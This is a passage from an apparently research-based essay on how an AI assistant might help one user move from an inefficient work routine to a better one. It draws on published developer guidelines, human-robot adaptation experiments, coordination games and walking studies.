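These sums are all in minutes, but the user may care more about something else. A designer could judge a convention by what the user wants now, what she would want on reflection, or measured outcomes. Suppose the analyst says she likes small steps, but the log shows that they take her twice as long. When asked about this, she explains that she notices odd sales figures while building each chart and would miss them in a finished draft. She still prefers small steps on reflection, and the time measurement left out something she values.

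Another user might give the opposite answer. He asks for small steps whenever he has a deadline, but in a quiet week he says he wishes he had learned to write briefs. The quiet-week wish is more considered, so it is probably the better guide to his routine as a whole. On the day of a deadline, though, the assistant should still work in small steps if he asks, because he is the one who would miss it.

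Measured outcomes can correct a user's beliefs, for example if she thinks that small steps take twenty minutes when they take thirty. But measurements can't determine how much weight she should give to speed. If she knows the figures, has tried the alternative and still prefers her routine, the routine isn't poor by her own standards.

Designers can easily abuse the idea of what a user would want if she thought harder, because they can claim she would want almost anything. The safest evidence is what she says after trying both routines. Even that is imperfect, since people may come to prefer whichever routine they used last. Asking her again a few weeks after the trial would help.

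### What developers' rules say about autonomy and reliance

The two best-known sets of published rules both give the final decision to the user. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant should briefly and respectfully point out when a user's course of action seems to conflict with her own long-term goals, and then respect her decision. An October 2025 revision also discouraged behaviour that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

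The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions about matters within their own lives, and not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, for example, but the assessment changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. The document also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

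Under either set of rules, an assistant could tell the analyst that full briefs would probably save her time, but it would have to accept her decision if she refused. Neither set specifies how large a saving must be to be worth mentioning. They also focus more on what the assistant should do in a conversation than on how a routine builds up over a year, which can happen even when each reply is exactly what the user asked for. Both companies revise these documents, so a designer should check the latest text.

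### The paternalism objection

The objection to changing people's routines is that the user knows her job and the designer doesn't. She may have reasons for her routine that never appear in a log, like the analyst who spots errors while building charts. Designers who set out to improve their users will sometimes burden people who were content. They may also confuse the user's interest with the company's. In the cursor experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, a machine moved people to its own optimum without any information about what they wanted.

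The usual reply is that adapting to every habit is also a choice that has effects. In David's account, typewriter manufacturers helped keep other layouts out by giving typists the one they already knew, without imposing it on anyone. If an assistant works in small steps because the analyst always has, she is less likely ever to see a complete draft. The assistant is part of her routine, so leaving her alone isn't neutral.

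This reply shows that a designer has to justify leaving a routine in place as well as changing it, but it doesn't justify changing the routine secretly. If the assistant starts producing complete drafts without asking and the change is a mistake, the analyst has to deal with the results and may not know why her routine has stopped working. If the assistant asks her first, a mistaken suggestion wastes only a few seconds of her time.

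Suggesting a switch takes so little of the user's time that it is often worth doing once, even if few users switch successfully. With the figures from the first example, a user with 100 tasks ahead of her would save 195 minutes in all by switching. If one in twenty users who read the suggestion switches successfully, and another one in twenty wastes an hour trying, the suggestion saves an average of 6.75 minutes per user and takes perhaps 15 seconds to read. Repeating it is worth much less, because the people most likely to accept have already done so and the rest have to read it again.

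### A decision rule

A designer can combine the break-even point with what is known about the user's wishes to choose between four responses.

- **Leave it.** This is right if she has too few tasks ahead to recover the cost, or if she has tried the alternative and prefers her own routine. It is also right if the only evidence against the routine is that it began by accident.
- **Mention it once.** This suits a gain that is likely but uncertain, or a user whose priorities are unclear. The assistant should name the alternative, give an honest estimate of the saving and the learning time, and accept the answer. It should record the reason for a refusal, so that it raises the matter again only if the reason no longer applies.
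- **Offer a trial.** A trial asks more of her, so she should have well over the break-even number of tasks ahead, with an allowance for the chance of no gain. Both sides also need to be able to change, and there has to be an outcome she cares about that they can measure.
- **Act at once.** This is for routines that could cause serious or irreversible harm, especially to other people. A break-even calculation is no help when one mistake could cost more than years of savings, and the user can't learn the risk from a long run of harmless results. The assistant should interrupt only the dangerous step and explain why. If a user has let every command run without approval for a year, for example, it should still stop before deleting the only copy of a client's records, and it can leave the rest of her routine alone.

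## Guiding one user to a better convention

A trial only helps if the user takes it up, and an assistant that pushes too hard may lose her trust. Roboticists have studied this problem more closely than language model developers have. A robot often has information about a task that the person working with it lacks, so it has to decide how long to keep pushing for a better method.

### When to lead and when to yield

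Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, programmed a robot arm to make this decision. A person steers the arm with a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. She wants to start with one bottle, but the other is the better choice, perhaps because hers is too heavy for the arm. The robot predicts her behaviour with a "bounded-memory adaptation model", which works as follows:

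1. The person and the robot each follow a mode, meaning a way of doing the task, such as going for the left bottle.
2. The person judges the robot's mode from its last few moves. (In the experiment, the model used only the last one.)
3. If the robot's mode differs from hers, she switches to it with probability α and keeps her own with probability 1 − α. This α is her adaptability.
4. The robot observes what she does next and updates its estimate of α.
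5. It leads if she seems likely enough to follow, and yields if she doesn't.

Suppose the robot considers five possible values of α, initially treats them as equally likely, and can tell which bottle she wants. After each disagreement, it multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that a person with that value would have done what she did. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

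| Value of α | At the start | She keeps her way once | She keeps her way twice | She switches at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average estimate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

One refusal halves the average estimate. The real robot also had to infer which bottle she wanted, because joystick movements are imprecise and a push straight ahead could mean either bottle.

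Whether leading the person is worthwhile depends on the rewards. The better bottle was worth 11 and the other 10, and each step on which the robot openly disagreed with the person reduced the reward by 0.32. Without that penalty, the robot would have ignored her, because only its own movements affected the bottles.

Ignoring discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, three steps of open disagreement reduce the total reward by 0.96, slightly less than the one point at stake, while four steps reduce it by 1.28. So a robot three steps from the better bottle should keep going whatever the user does. Something similar happened in simulations, where some users who never adapted still ended up at the better bottle because they had begun by moving straight ahead and the arm was nearly there by the time the robot recognised how stubborn they were.

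When the arm is further away, the robot needs her to switch. One step of disagreement loses 0.32 points and wins one point with probability α, so it is worth trying only if α is above 0.32. The estimate of α starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25 after one refusal, so with these numbers the robot should try once and give way if she refuses.

This assumes that the robot is right about the bottles. If it is only 70% sure, and leading her to the wrong bottle loses a point, the expected gain from switching falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It should then lead only if α is above 0.8 (0.32 ÷ 0.4). A language assistant will often be less than 70% sure of what suits its user.

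The researchers also chose the figure of 0.32 rather than measuring how disagreement affects trust. At 0.1, nine steps of disagreement would have been worth the gain. A designer who copies the method has to decide how much a user's patience is worth, and the robot's behaviour depends heavily on that decision.

### Fifty-one people and a robot arm

Each of 51 people said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. The first always went to the better bottle and ignored the joystick, the second always helped the person reach their preferred bottle, and the third used the model.

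With the third robot, 9 of 16 people chose the better bottle in the last trial. With the robot that only helped, 15 of 17 chose the worse bottle in all three trials. The third robot seems to have caused the change, since only one of the people who switched gave an unrelated reason. But 12 of the 16 had chosen the better bottle at least once, so three switched and then went back within a single session.

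People trusted the robot that used the model (3.94 out of 5 on average) more than the stubborn robot, which ignored them. Their trust didn't differ significantly from trust in the robot that only helped, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Surprise may explain part of the lower trust in the stubborn robot. The researchers warned people using the other two robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't report warning people who used the stubborn robot, which was the most likely to disobey.

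The experiment is weaker evidence about poor conventions than its results suggest. The robot had the right answer because the researchers had assigned it, and the gain was only a tenth of the task's value. More importantly, the better bottle was better only in the robot's reward function, so people who switched couldn't see that they had gained anything. The study shows that people will follow a robot's lead, but it doesn't show that they were glad to have done so.

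An experiment by Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, also supports the point about stubborn partners. People caught moving targets with various computer partners, then chose between two they had played with. The partner that ignored their moves was chosen only 20% to 23% of the time, although its teams had the highest scores when targets were scarce. People also preferred partners whose scores were close to their own. When the assistant writes a complete draft, it does most of the visible work, so the analyst might like the faster routine less for that reason alone.

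### Asking instead of insisting

The arm could show disagreement only by moving, but the robot in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) could also speak. In an online task, 151 people each worked with a robot to carry a table out of a room. It was better for the robot to face the door, where its sensors could detect the exit, but the instructions tempted people to turn the table the other way. When the person and the robot turned in opposite directions, the table didn't move.

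| How the robot could respond to disagreement | People who adopted the better way |
|---|---|
| By its movements only | 60% |
| By its movements and "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| By its movements and a request such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Only the request produced a statistically significant improvement over movement alone. Trust also stayed about the same with the request, but the researchers could not show this for the claim to know best. Some people thought the robot was arrogant or wrong. In a follow-up, the robot dropped "I think" and said that it knew the best way. This persuaded 90% of people, not significantly more than before, and did not increase their trust.

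An assistant should still give reasons for its requests. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a study of driving in which reasons such as "There is an obstacle ahead" worked better than announcements of what the car was doing. A driver can look for the obstacle, whereas the people carrying the table couldn't check whether the robot knew best. The analyst can also check a statement that her last three reports took about thirty messages each.

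The 100% figure is also slightly worrying, because an assistant that gives bad advice will do the most harm to its most cooperative users. Before the main experiment, the researchers had people do the task twice. In the second round, the robot claimed to know the best way and then pushed for whichever goal the pair had not reached in the first. For people who had followed it to the better goal, this was the worse one. People who had been moderately or very adaptable in the first round mostly followed the robot anyway.

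Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated a person's adaptability from the same preparatory work:

α = (number of times the person switched to the robot's way) ÷ (number of disagreements)

They separately estimated how often people switched after a spoken request, dividing the number of switches by the number of requests. Most people followed a request immediately, so an estimate from silent disagreements would have been too low.

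With one user and a monthly report, these ratios are very rough. After a single refusal the formula gives zero, which would mean the analyst never accepts anything, whereas the table above gives 0.25. The model also treats α as fixed during the task, though a person may refuse on a busy day and accept a week later. A low α can come from either a stubborn user or one who knows something the assistant doesn't. The assistant is usually right to yield in both cases, but only the second user has a reason that it should record.

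### From robots to a language assistant

The analyst's situation is more like carrying the table than steering the arm, because neither she nor the assistant can reach the better convention alone. If the assistant expressed its disagreement by acting differently, it would have to guess at the whole report, whereas a suggestion takes only a few seconds of her time.

The robot experiments therefore suggest a simple procedure in which the assistant says what it has noticed, offers a trial, makes the first step easy, and stops if the user refuses. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure with a language assistant, but there is evidence on each part.

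### When correct advice does harm

An assistant that recommends the best method can leave its user worse off than if it had said nothing. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a task of at most two steps. Going left at the first step ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The user normally goes left at the first step, and she would pick at random if she reached the second.

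The best plan is to go right twice, so suppose the assistant recommends that, and she accepts each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α she rejects the first suggestion and gets 0.5. If she accepts it, she gets 1 when she also accepts the second, and 0 on average when she doesn't. Her expected reward is

0.5(1 − α) + α²

Her expected reward is more than 0.5 only if α is above 0.5. The advice does most harm at α = 0.25, where her expected reward is about 0.44, because she would sometimes follow it far enough to reach the risky choice but rarely far enough to benefit.

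A full brief creates a similar risk. The analyst saves time if she writes one and then carefully checks the draft. If she writes the brief but skips the check, she may send the board a report with the wrong month's figures, which is worse than thirty tedious messages. An assistant should propose the brief only if she is likely to check the draft too, or build the checking into the trial.

Dieckow and Murena also prove that if the assistant knows how the user behaves and how likely she is to accept a suggestion, well-chosen suggestions never leave her worse off on average. In their simulations, the most damaging error was greatly overestimating how likely she was to accept. This is easy to do because a user who does what the assistant suggested might have done it anyway. Suppose the assistant thinks α, the probability that she accepts a suggestion, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and she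 then does what it suggested. The probability that α is 0.8 rises from 50% to 80% if she would never have done so by herself, but only to 60% if she would have done so half the time.

When simulated users became less receptive over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for the situations that mattered most. This is a reason for the assistant to stop after a refusal and not use up the analyst's attention on minor chart tips. But all of this evidence comes from simulated users in a small grid world, and Dieckow and Murena say tests with people are still to come.

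### Offers that the assistant can keep

The analyst will write a full brief only if she expects a complete draft in return, so the assistant has to change her expectations before it can change her behaviour. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested how much messages help with this. They took a learning algorithm that had done well against other algorithms in repeated two-player games but often failed to cooperate with people. They then let it announce its plans and respond to its partner's proposals, using a fixed list of messages.

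In the final study, 66 people played three games against each other and against the algorithm, without knowing which they were facing. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and the algorithm. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, which builds on this work, notes that the same algorithm often fails with people when it can't talk to them.

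The messages were free and didn't bind anyone, so they must have worked by changing what each side expected. The algorithm based its messages on what it planned to do, and it usually followed through. It also rarely stopped cooperating once both sides had started. Many people broke promises or tried to gain an advantage when cooperation was going well, which nearly always left them worse off. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as the algorithm, pairs of people would have cooperated almost as well as pairs of algorithms.

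The analyst's assistant would break a promise if it offered a complete draft and then asked about the first chart because of an old note about approving each step. Before the assistant makes the offer, the designer should suspend that note and check that the model can handle a report of this length.

Players in these games had partly conflicting interests, so fear of exploitation made cooperation harder. The analyst has less to fear, but she still has to guess what the assistant is trying to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with about 1,000 people in all, including a game in which a person and an AI had to reach matching goals without talking. Agents did better when they were trained to account for what a person would infer from their movements. If the assistant suddenly stopped asking questions,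 the analyst might infer that it had become careless, so it should explain the change before making it.

Promising to agree with everything is also a poor way to win cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with language-model agents before deciding whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but less often with selfish agents or with agents designed to be cooperative. People had a new partner each round, so the study is weak evidence about a relationship that has lasted a year.

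### An easy first step

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) studied how groups escape a poor equilibrium. Groups of four played employees of a firm for thirty rounds. Each player chose an effort level of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and everyone's bonus depended on the lowest effort in the group. For the first ten rounds the bonus was small, and 45 of the 58 groups ended up with a minimum effort of zero.

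The researchers then raised the bonus for most groups. Of the 38 groups that had been at zero before the rise, 15 had all four members at the highest effort by round 20, and 11 were still at zero. Larger rises worked no better than smaller ones. Stopping the game and announcing the same bonus again had no effect on the group minimum.

The smallest bonus increase hardly changed how sure someone had to be of the others before raising her effort. If she raised it by one level, she would lose 50 experimental pesetas unless all three others followed. If they did, she would gain 10 under the old bonus and 30 under the new one. To break even, she had to be about 94% sure of each of them before the increase and about 85% sure after it. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal that it was time to change. An assistant's offer can serve the same purpose, and it needs to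 persuade only one person. Brandts and Cooper mention that in earlier experiments, pairs almost always reached the best outcome.

Small steps by the players were less useful than large ones. Groups tended to recover if several members immediately raised their effort by at least two levels, though this relationship just missed statistical significance. The number who raised it at all made no clear difference. A partial brief may likewise leave the assistant with as many questions as before, so a first trial should be easy but still use the full convention. The assistant could fill in a full brief from the analyst's earlier answers for her to edit, or they could try the complete routine on a one-page summary.

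Some gains outlasted the larger bonus. Ten groups had a large bonus increase and then returned to the original bonus, and eight of them had escaped zero by then. Four of the eight held or regained their level, and the other four slipped. In the two that regained it, the other members kept up their effort after somebody cut theirs. Similarly, if the analyst sends one short instruction in a busy month, the assistant should help her with it and still be ready to do the whole task the next time she sends a brief.

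### When to raise it

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers who used an assistant for five days of their normal work. The assistant offered help at three points, and the researchers logged 229 offers.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Programmer opened the suggestion | Programmer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
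| After the programmer saved a finished set of changes (a "commit") | 155 | 52% | not reported |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the programmer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The best time to make an offer was when people had just finished something, and the worst was just after they had turned something down. One programmer said offers made then felt "like advertisement". This suggests raising the better convention with the analyst once she has accepted the finished report.

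Timing may not fully explain the result, because the assistant offered a review after a commit but alternatives or explanations after a rejected edit. Opening a suggestion also doesn't mean that a programmer changed how they work, and only 27% of the programmers rated the suggestions as reliable.

Other research suggests there is no single right moment to make a suggestion. The writers studied in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged timing by whether a suggestion fitted what they were trying to do at the time. They found suggestions unobtrusive when they appeared at the edge of the screen and faded if ignored. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites findings that people's receptiveness depends on what they are doing, what the message is about, who sends it and how they have responded before. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a test of timing in group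 chats, accepts several moments as correct and treats lasting disagreement between participants as real variation in what people want.

A dismissal is weak evidence that the user dislikes the suggestion. In interviews that Kuo and colleagues held before their main study, programmers said they often rejected suggestions because they were moving to another task, not because they disapproved. The assistant should still stop when the analyst dismisses an offer, but it shouldn't store a note that she dislikes full briefs.

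### A sample exchange

Suppose the analyst has just approved her March report. The assistant writes: "Your last three sales reports took about thirty messages each, and you gave the same answers to most of my questions. Next month, would you like to try giving me everything at the start? I'd send back a complete draft for you to check, and we could switch back at any time. I've used this month's answers to draft a brief, which you can edit." She replies, "OK, but I'm busy until the 10th." When she opens the April report on the 12th, the assistant shows her the brief first.

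The offer gives her a fact she can check, a specific request and a way out. The assistant makes it at the end of one task and repeats it at the start of the next, so she doesn't have to remember it for a month. The offer could still go wrong in several ways.

The assistant might break its promise because its old note is still active, and she would then be less likely to believe the next offer. Promising "at most one round of questions" would also be safer than promising none, because a problem may come up in April that no brief could have covered.

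The draft brief could carry over the old convention. Perhaps the March report had six charts only because the assistant kept asking whether she wanted another. If she approves the brief without reading it, the assistant will produce the same six charts faster. The assistant could reduce this risk by marking the choices it is least sure of and leaving her to fill in the report's purpose.

Her "OK" mostly shows that she is willing to try a full brief, since everyone in the table experiment who heard a request ended up complying. The assistant shouldn't save the full brief as her preference before the trial is over, because she may agree to it without it suiting her.

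If she had instead said no because she catches odd sales figures while building the charts, the assistant could have mentioned full briefs again once it could flag such figures itself. If she had only said "not now", it could have shown her the brief once more at the start of a quieter month. If she had ignored the message, it should have carried on with small steps, without taking her silence as agreement or a lasting refusal.

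## Using variation and timing to leave a poor convention

The assistant can make an offer like that only if it has a better convention to suggest. If neither it nor the person knows of one, one of them has to try something different. Theory and experiments with groups suggest that even random departures from a convention can help, but they help one person and one assistant much less than they help a large group.

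### How mistakes select a convention

In the briefing game, a pair stuck with short instructions and small steps is at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though larger changes could lead to a better arrangement. An occasional mistake can start the pair moving toward that arrangement.

Two papers model what happens to conventions when people never stop making mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" keep occurring. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players drawn from a large population make the best reply to a sample of what others have done, apart from occasional mistakes. In both models, enough mistakes sometimes coincide to tip the population from one convention to another. If mistakes are rare and there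 are two conventions, the population typically spends almost all its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave, which economists call stochastically stable.

Suppose the user and the assistant each remember the other's last twenty sessions and choose the best reply to them. In the poor convention, the user starts writing full briefs once the assistant has done the whole task by mistake in six of those sessions, since 6/20 is just above her threshold of 2/7. Leaving the good convention takes at least twelve mistakes, because the assistant returns to small steps only when twelve of the user's last twenty messages were short. In the long run, the pair would therefore nearly always use full briefs.

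Waiting for enough mistakes to change the convention can take a very long time. If the assistant makes a mistake in 5% of sessions, the chance of six or more in any twenty is about 1 in 3,000. At one report a month, the pair could expect to wait more than a thousand years for that to happen. With mistakes in 20% of sessions, the chance rises to about 1 in 5, but each mistaken whole task scores 0 instead of 3, so the pair loses a fifth of its score while it waits.

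A workable halfway stage makes the wait much shorter. If the pair could leave the poor convention in two stages of three mistakes each, they would have about a 1 in 13 chance of completing a stage in any twenty sessions, even with the lower rate of mistakes. For example, the analyst could start by asking for all her charts in one message, which would save time even if she went no further.

Rare mistakes don't always favour the better convention. Kandori and colleagues show that in large populations playing symmetric games with two options, mistakes favour the risk-dominant option, which is the better choice when others are equally likely to pick either. Suppose a hunter gets 5 from a shared stag, 3 from rabbits whatever the others do, and nothing from chasing a stag alone. Chasing the stag is worthwhile only if more than three fifths of the others join in. Mistakes by about two fifths of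 the hunters can end stag hunting, but starting it takes mistakes by about three fifths, so rare mistakes favour hunting rabbits.

### Noisy bots in a colouring puzzle

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested the effect of random moves on groups of people. They recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 games, each on a different network of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, but players saw only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes and earned more the sooner the group finished.

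Groups often got stuck with a few conflicts left that no single player could fix by changing colour. To get unstuck, someone had to pick a colour that looked wrong.

In 180 of the games, bots replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours, except that some bots chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Without bots, 20 of the 30 groups finished, and the median time was 232.4 seconds. When bots that chose at random 10% of the time held the three best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups finished, and the median fell to 103.1 seconds. Bots in those positions that never chose at random, or did so 30% of the time, made no significant difference.

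Central bots that never moved at random reduced the number of conflicts but prolonged the ones that nobody could fix alone. Bots that moved at random 30% of the time shortened those stuck conflicts but created more conflicts overall. Only the bots with 10% randomness reduced both the number of conflicts and the length of the stuck ones. They also changed how people played, so that even pairs of people with no bot next to them spent less time stuck. These bots had no information about the solution, yet they helped about as much as fixing three positions from the start at colours that belonged to a solution.

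These results are not a good reason to copy the 10% figure. Shirado and Christakis tried nine combinations of bot randomness and position, with 20 games each, and only one differed significantly from groups without bots. Groups whose bots had 30% randomness and the least connected positions had an even lower median time of 70.6 seconds, but six of the 20 never finished, and the overall difference from groups without bots could easily be due to chance.

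The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied people also were with their neighbours. This is a problem for a designer who relies on ratings, because people preferred the bots with no randomness to the ones that helped them most.

In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) used simulations to study how much randomness is useful. With two colours, the smallest network in their study that can get stuck has six players. The two in the middle are connected to each other, and each also has two outer neighbours. If the middle two are both blue and the outer four are all orange, each middle player has one conflict (a neighbour with the same colour) and would have two after switching. When players start with random colours and only make moves that reduce their own conflicts, the group gets stuck in this way 24%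 of the time. A few random moves free the group, but with too many, someone is always choosing a wrong colour. In densely connected networks, randomness was mostly a hindrance.

Some of the simulated agents moved at random only when they had a conflict they couldn't fix, or only when their neighbours had stopped changing too. Agents without a conflict stayed put, which lowers the risk of too much randomness. An assistant could similarly try something new only where a problem has persisted. But the analyst never complains about her routine, so her assistant would need another trigger, such as evidence that similar users finish much sooner.

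### Why random behaviour doesn't suit one user

In the colouring game, a bot could correct a wrong colour a second and a half later, and the whole group shared the benefit. But when an assistant guesses wrong on a whole report, one person loses time and may gain nothing.

Random moves by the assistant also don't take the pair to the better convention. Suppose the assistant does the whole task in a random 10% of sessions, whatever the user writes. The average scores are then:

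- short instruction: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- full brief: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

The user is right to keep sending short instructions, but she has lost 0.3 a session. If the assistant does the whole task 30% of the time, a short instruction scores 2.1 and a full brief scores 2.2. The full brief is now slightly better for her, but both scores are below the 3 she had before. If she and the assistant agree to change together, they can score 5 from the first session, minus whatever they lose while learning.

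The bots had to move at random because they couldn't talk to anyone or see the whole network. An assistant can usually explain the change it wants to try, and ask first. Telling people may not spoil the effect, even in a group. In a further 20 games with 340 people, players could see which of their neighbours were bots. These groups seemed to take longer, typically about 153 seconds instead of 103. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few games the study could have missed a real slowdown.

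### Leading people to a cheaper way of walking

The analyst may ignore a suggestion because she has never experienced its benefits. Experiments on walking show how much a short experience can matter. In *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019) fitted 36 people with robotic exoskeletons at the knees. The exoskeletons resisted more when people stepped faster, which made the least tiring step rate lower than their usual one. In the team's earlier measurements, people who adapted took about 6% fewer steps per minute and used 8% less energy.

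Nobody told the walkers how the resistance worked. After twelve minutes on a treadmill, only six of the 36 had found a gait that used less energy, with a step rate 8% below their usual one. The other 30 were still walking at about their usual rate. The six had slightly more variable steps to begin with, which may have helped them notice that the slower rate took less energy.

Selinger and colleagues then led the others through different step rates, mostly with a metronome, and afterwards let them choose their own. The table shows what people did when they were first free to choose.

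| What they had just experienced | What they did next |
|---|---|
| A low, cheap rate, 15% below their usual one | Settled close to the cheapest rate within about half a minute |
| A high, tiring rate, 10% above their usual one | Returned to their usual rate within seconds |
| The whole range of rates, ending at their usual one | Stayed at their usual rate |

The first two rows come from only four and five people, respectively. Still, the people in the third row had also walked at the lower-energy rates and didn't go back to them. Their experience just before choosing seems to have mattered more than how much experience they had.

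Selinger and colleagues built a learning model that may explain this. When walking gets more tiring, the model raises its estimate of the energy needed at every step rate, so no other rate looks better than the current one. It starts trying other rates only after a step takes less energy than predicted. Likewise, an analyst whose sales report takes longer than usual one month might conclude that sales reports are slow to make, without suspecting her way of making them.

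More variation without any guidance wasn't enough. In *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019) sent ten people with similar exoskeletons along outdoor paths with slopes and bends. Their steps varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill, so they often happened on the gaits that used the least energy. After 20 minutes and two kilometres, they still hadn't consistently moved towards those gaits, though the slopes also changed how tiring each step was, which may have hidden the saving. Simha, Wong and colleagues found in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation* (2021) that a stronger incentive didn't help either. But people can adapt quickly once they start. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015), they reached the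 new optimum within minutes, even when the saving was small.

Walking differs from office work because every step gives feedback and no partner has to change too. A tiring gait can also have a purpose. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) describes an experiment in which people walking downhill saved energy when asked to relax. Without that instruction, they seem to prefer a gait that uses more energy but is more stable. The analyst who notices odd sales figures while building her charts may likewise be accepting extra effort in return for a benefit.

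With that caution, the experiments suggest letting the user experience a good result and asking her to choose while it is fresh. The assistant could use the March data and the analyst's answers to write a complete report in one go, and show it beside the one that took thirty messages. The March report is already finished, so she risks nothing. The comparison makes full briefs look better than they should, because the assistant learned what she wanted from those thirty messages. She can see what a complete draft looks like, but not how long a good brief takes to write.

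### Help before or after the user's own attempt

Leading a user to a method may also stop her from thinking of others. Battu (2026), in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, gives a mathematical model in which the same amount of help has different effects depending on when it comes. *B* is the share of the possible approaches that the user has worked out for herself, from 0 to 1. *C* measures how far her thinking has narrowed around the approach the assistant gave her. *A* is 1 while the assistant is supplying an approach and 0 while she works alone. The two quantities change over time as follows:

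d*B*/d*t* = ρ(1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)

d*C*/d*t* = α*A*(1 − *B*) − δ*C*

Here ρ is how fast she finds approaches by herself, α is how strongly help narrows her thinking, and δ is how fast the narrowing fades. Because of the factor (1 − *B*) in the second equation, help narrows her thinking most when she has few ideas of her own.

Suppose she has one period with help and one without, each of length *L* = 5. She starts with no approaches of her own, and α = 1, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

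- **Help first:** *B* stays at 0 while the assistant helps, and *C* rises to (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.1 = 3.93. She then works alone, and *C* fades to 3.93 × e^(−0.5) = 2.39.
- **Help later:** She works alone first, and *B* rises to 1 − e^(−2.5) = 0.92. The help then has only 8% of its full narrowing effect, so *C* ends at 3.93 × e^(−2.5) = 0.32.

Both schedules contain the same amount of help and leave the user with the same *B* of 0.92, but the narrowing is about seven times greater when help comes first. The narrowing fades once the help stops, with *C* halving about every seven units of time. When help comes first, *C* takes another 20 units, twice the length of the whole exercise, to fall to 0.32.

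The order reverses when ρ is below δ. With ρ = 0.05, helping first still leaves 2.39, but helping later leaves 3.93 × e^(−0.25) = 3.06. Waiting hardly protects the user because she finds so little by herself, and the later help has had no time to fade.

Battu has no data to support this theory. The paper proposes an experiment in which people work out how a small system behaves, get identical help either immediately or after exploring alone, and then solve related problems without help. If both groups explored equally widely on those final problems, that would count against the model. The model treats every approach the user finds as equally valuable, and it applies to help that supplies a single approach. An assistant that offered several competing approaches might instead widen the user's thinking.

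People in the walking experiments needed guidance before they would explore, which seems to conflict with the model. But 30 of the 36 walkers found nothing by themselves in twelve minutes, so waiting longer might not have helped much. After a year of one routine, the analyst is probably like them and should see an example soon. Someone starting an unfamiliar kind of analysis, with her own ideas about how to do it, is better suited to later help. The assistant could ask her to sketch a plan before it proposes one.

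### Choosing what to vary, and when

Trying a new convention is safest on finished work, because nothing depends on the result. On live work it needs the most advance notice, because the user has to change too.

| What varies | Example | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| A finished task | Redoing the March report from a single brief | A label saying that it is only a comparison |
| An extra beside the usual reply | Drawing the chart she asked for and offering the next three | None beyond the offer itself |
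| When help arrives | Asking what sales total she expects before showing the draft | An explanation the first time, and a way to skip it |
| The whole convention | A full brief in return for a complete draft | Her agreement beforehand |

The third row may also help with complacency. A user who writes down the total she expects has to think about the figures before seeing the assistant's draft, and can then check the draft against her total. Asking for this occasionally would take less of her time than handing her the whole task for a while, though nobody seems to have tested whether it works as well.

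How much the assistant varies should depend on how much time the user is willing to lose, which a percentage from a colouring game doesn't measure. Suppose she accepts losing 1% of her time on a task, and a failed trial takes 20 extra minutes. A half-hour task done on 240 days a year takes 7,200 minutes, so she would accept losing 72 minutes, enough for three failed trials. A half-hour monthly report takes 360 minutes a year, and 1% of that is less than four minutes, so even one failed trial would exceed her limit. For that report, the assistant should use finished reports or ask whether she would accept a larger loss.

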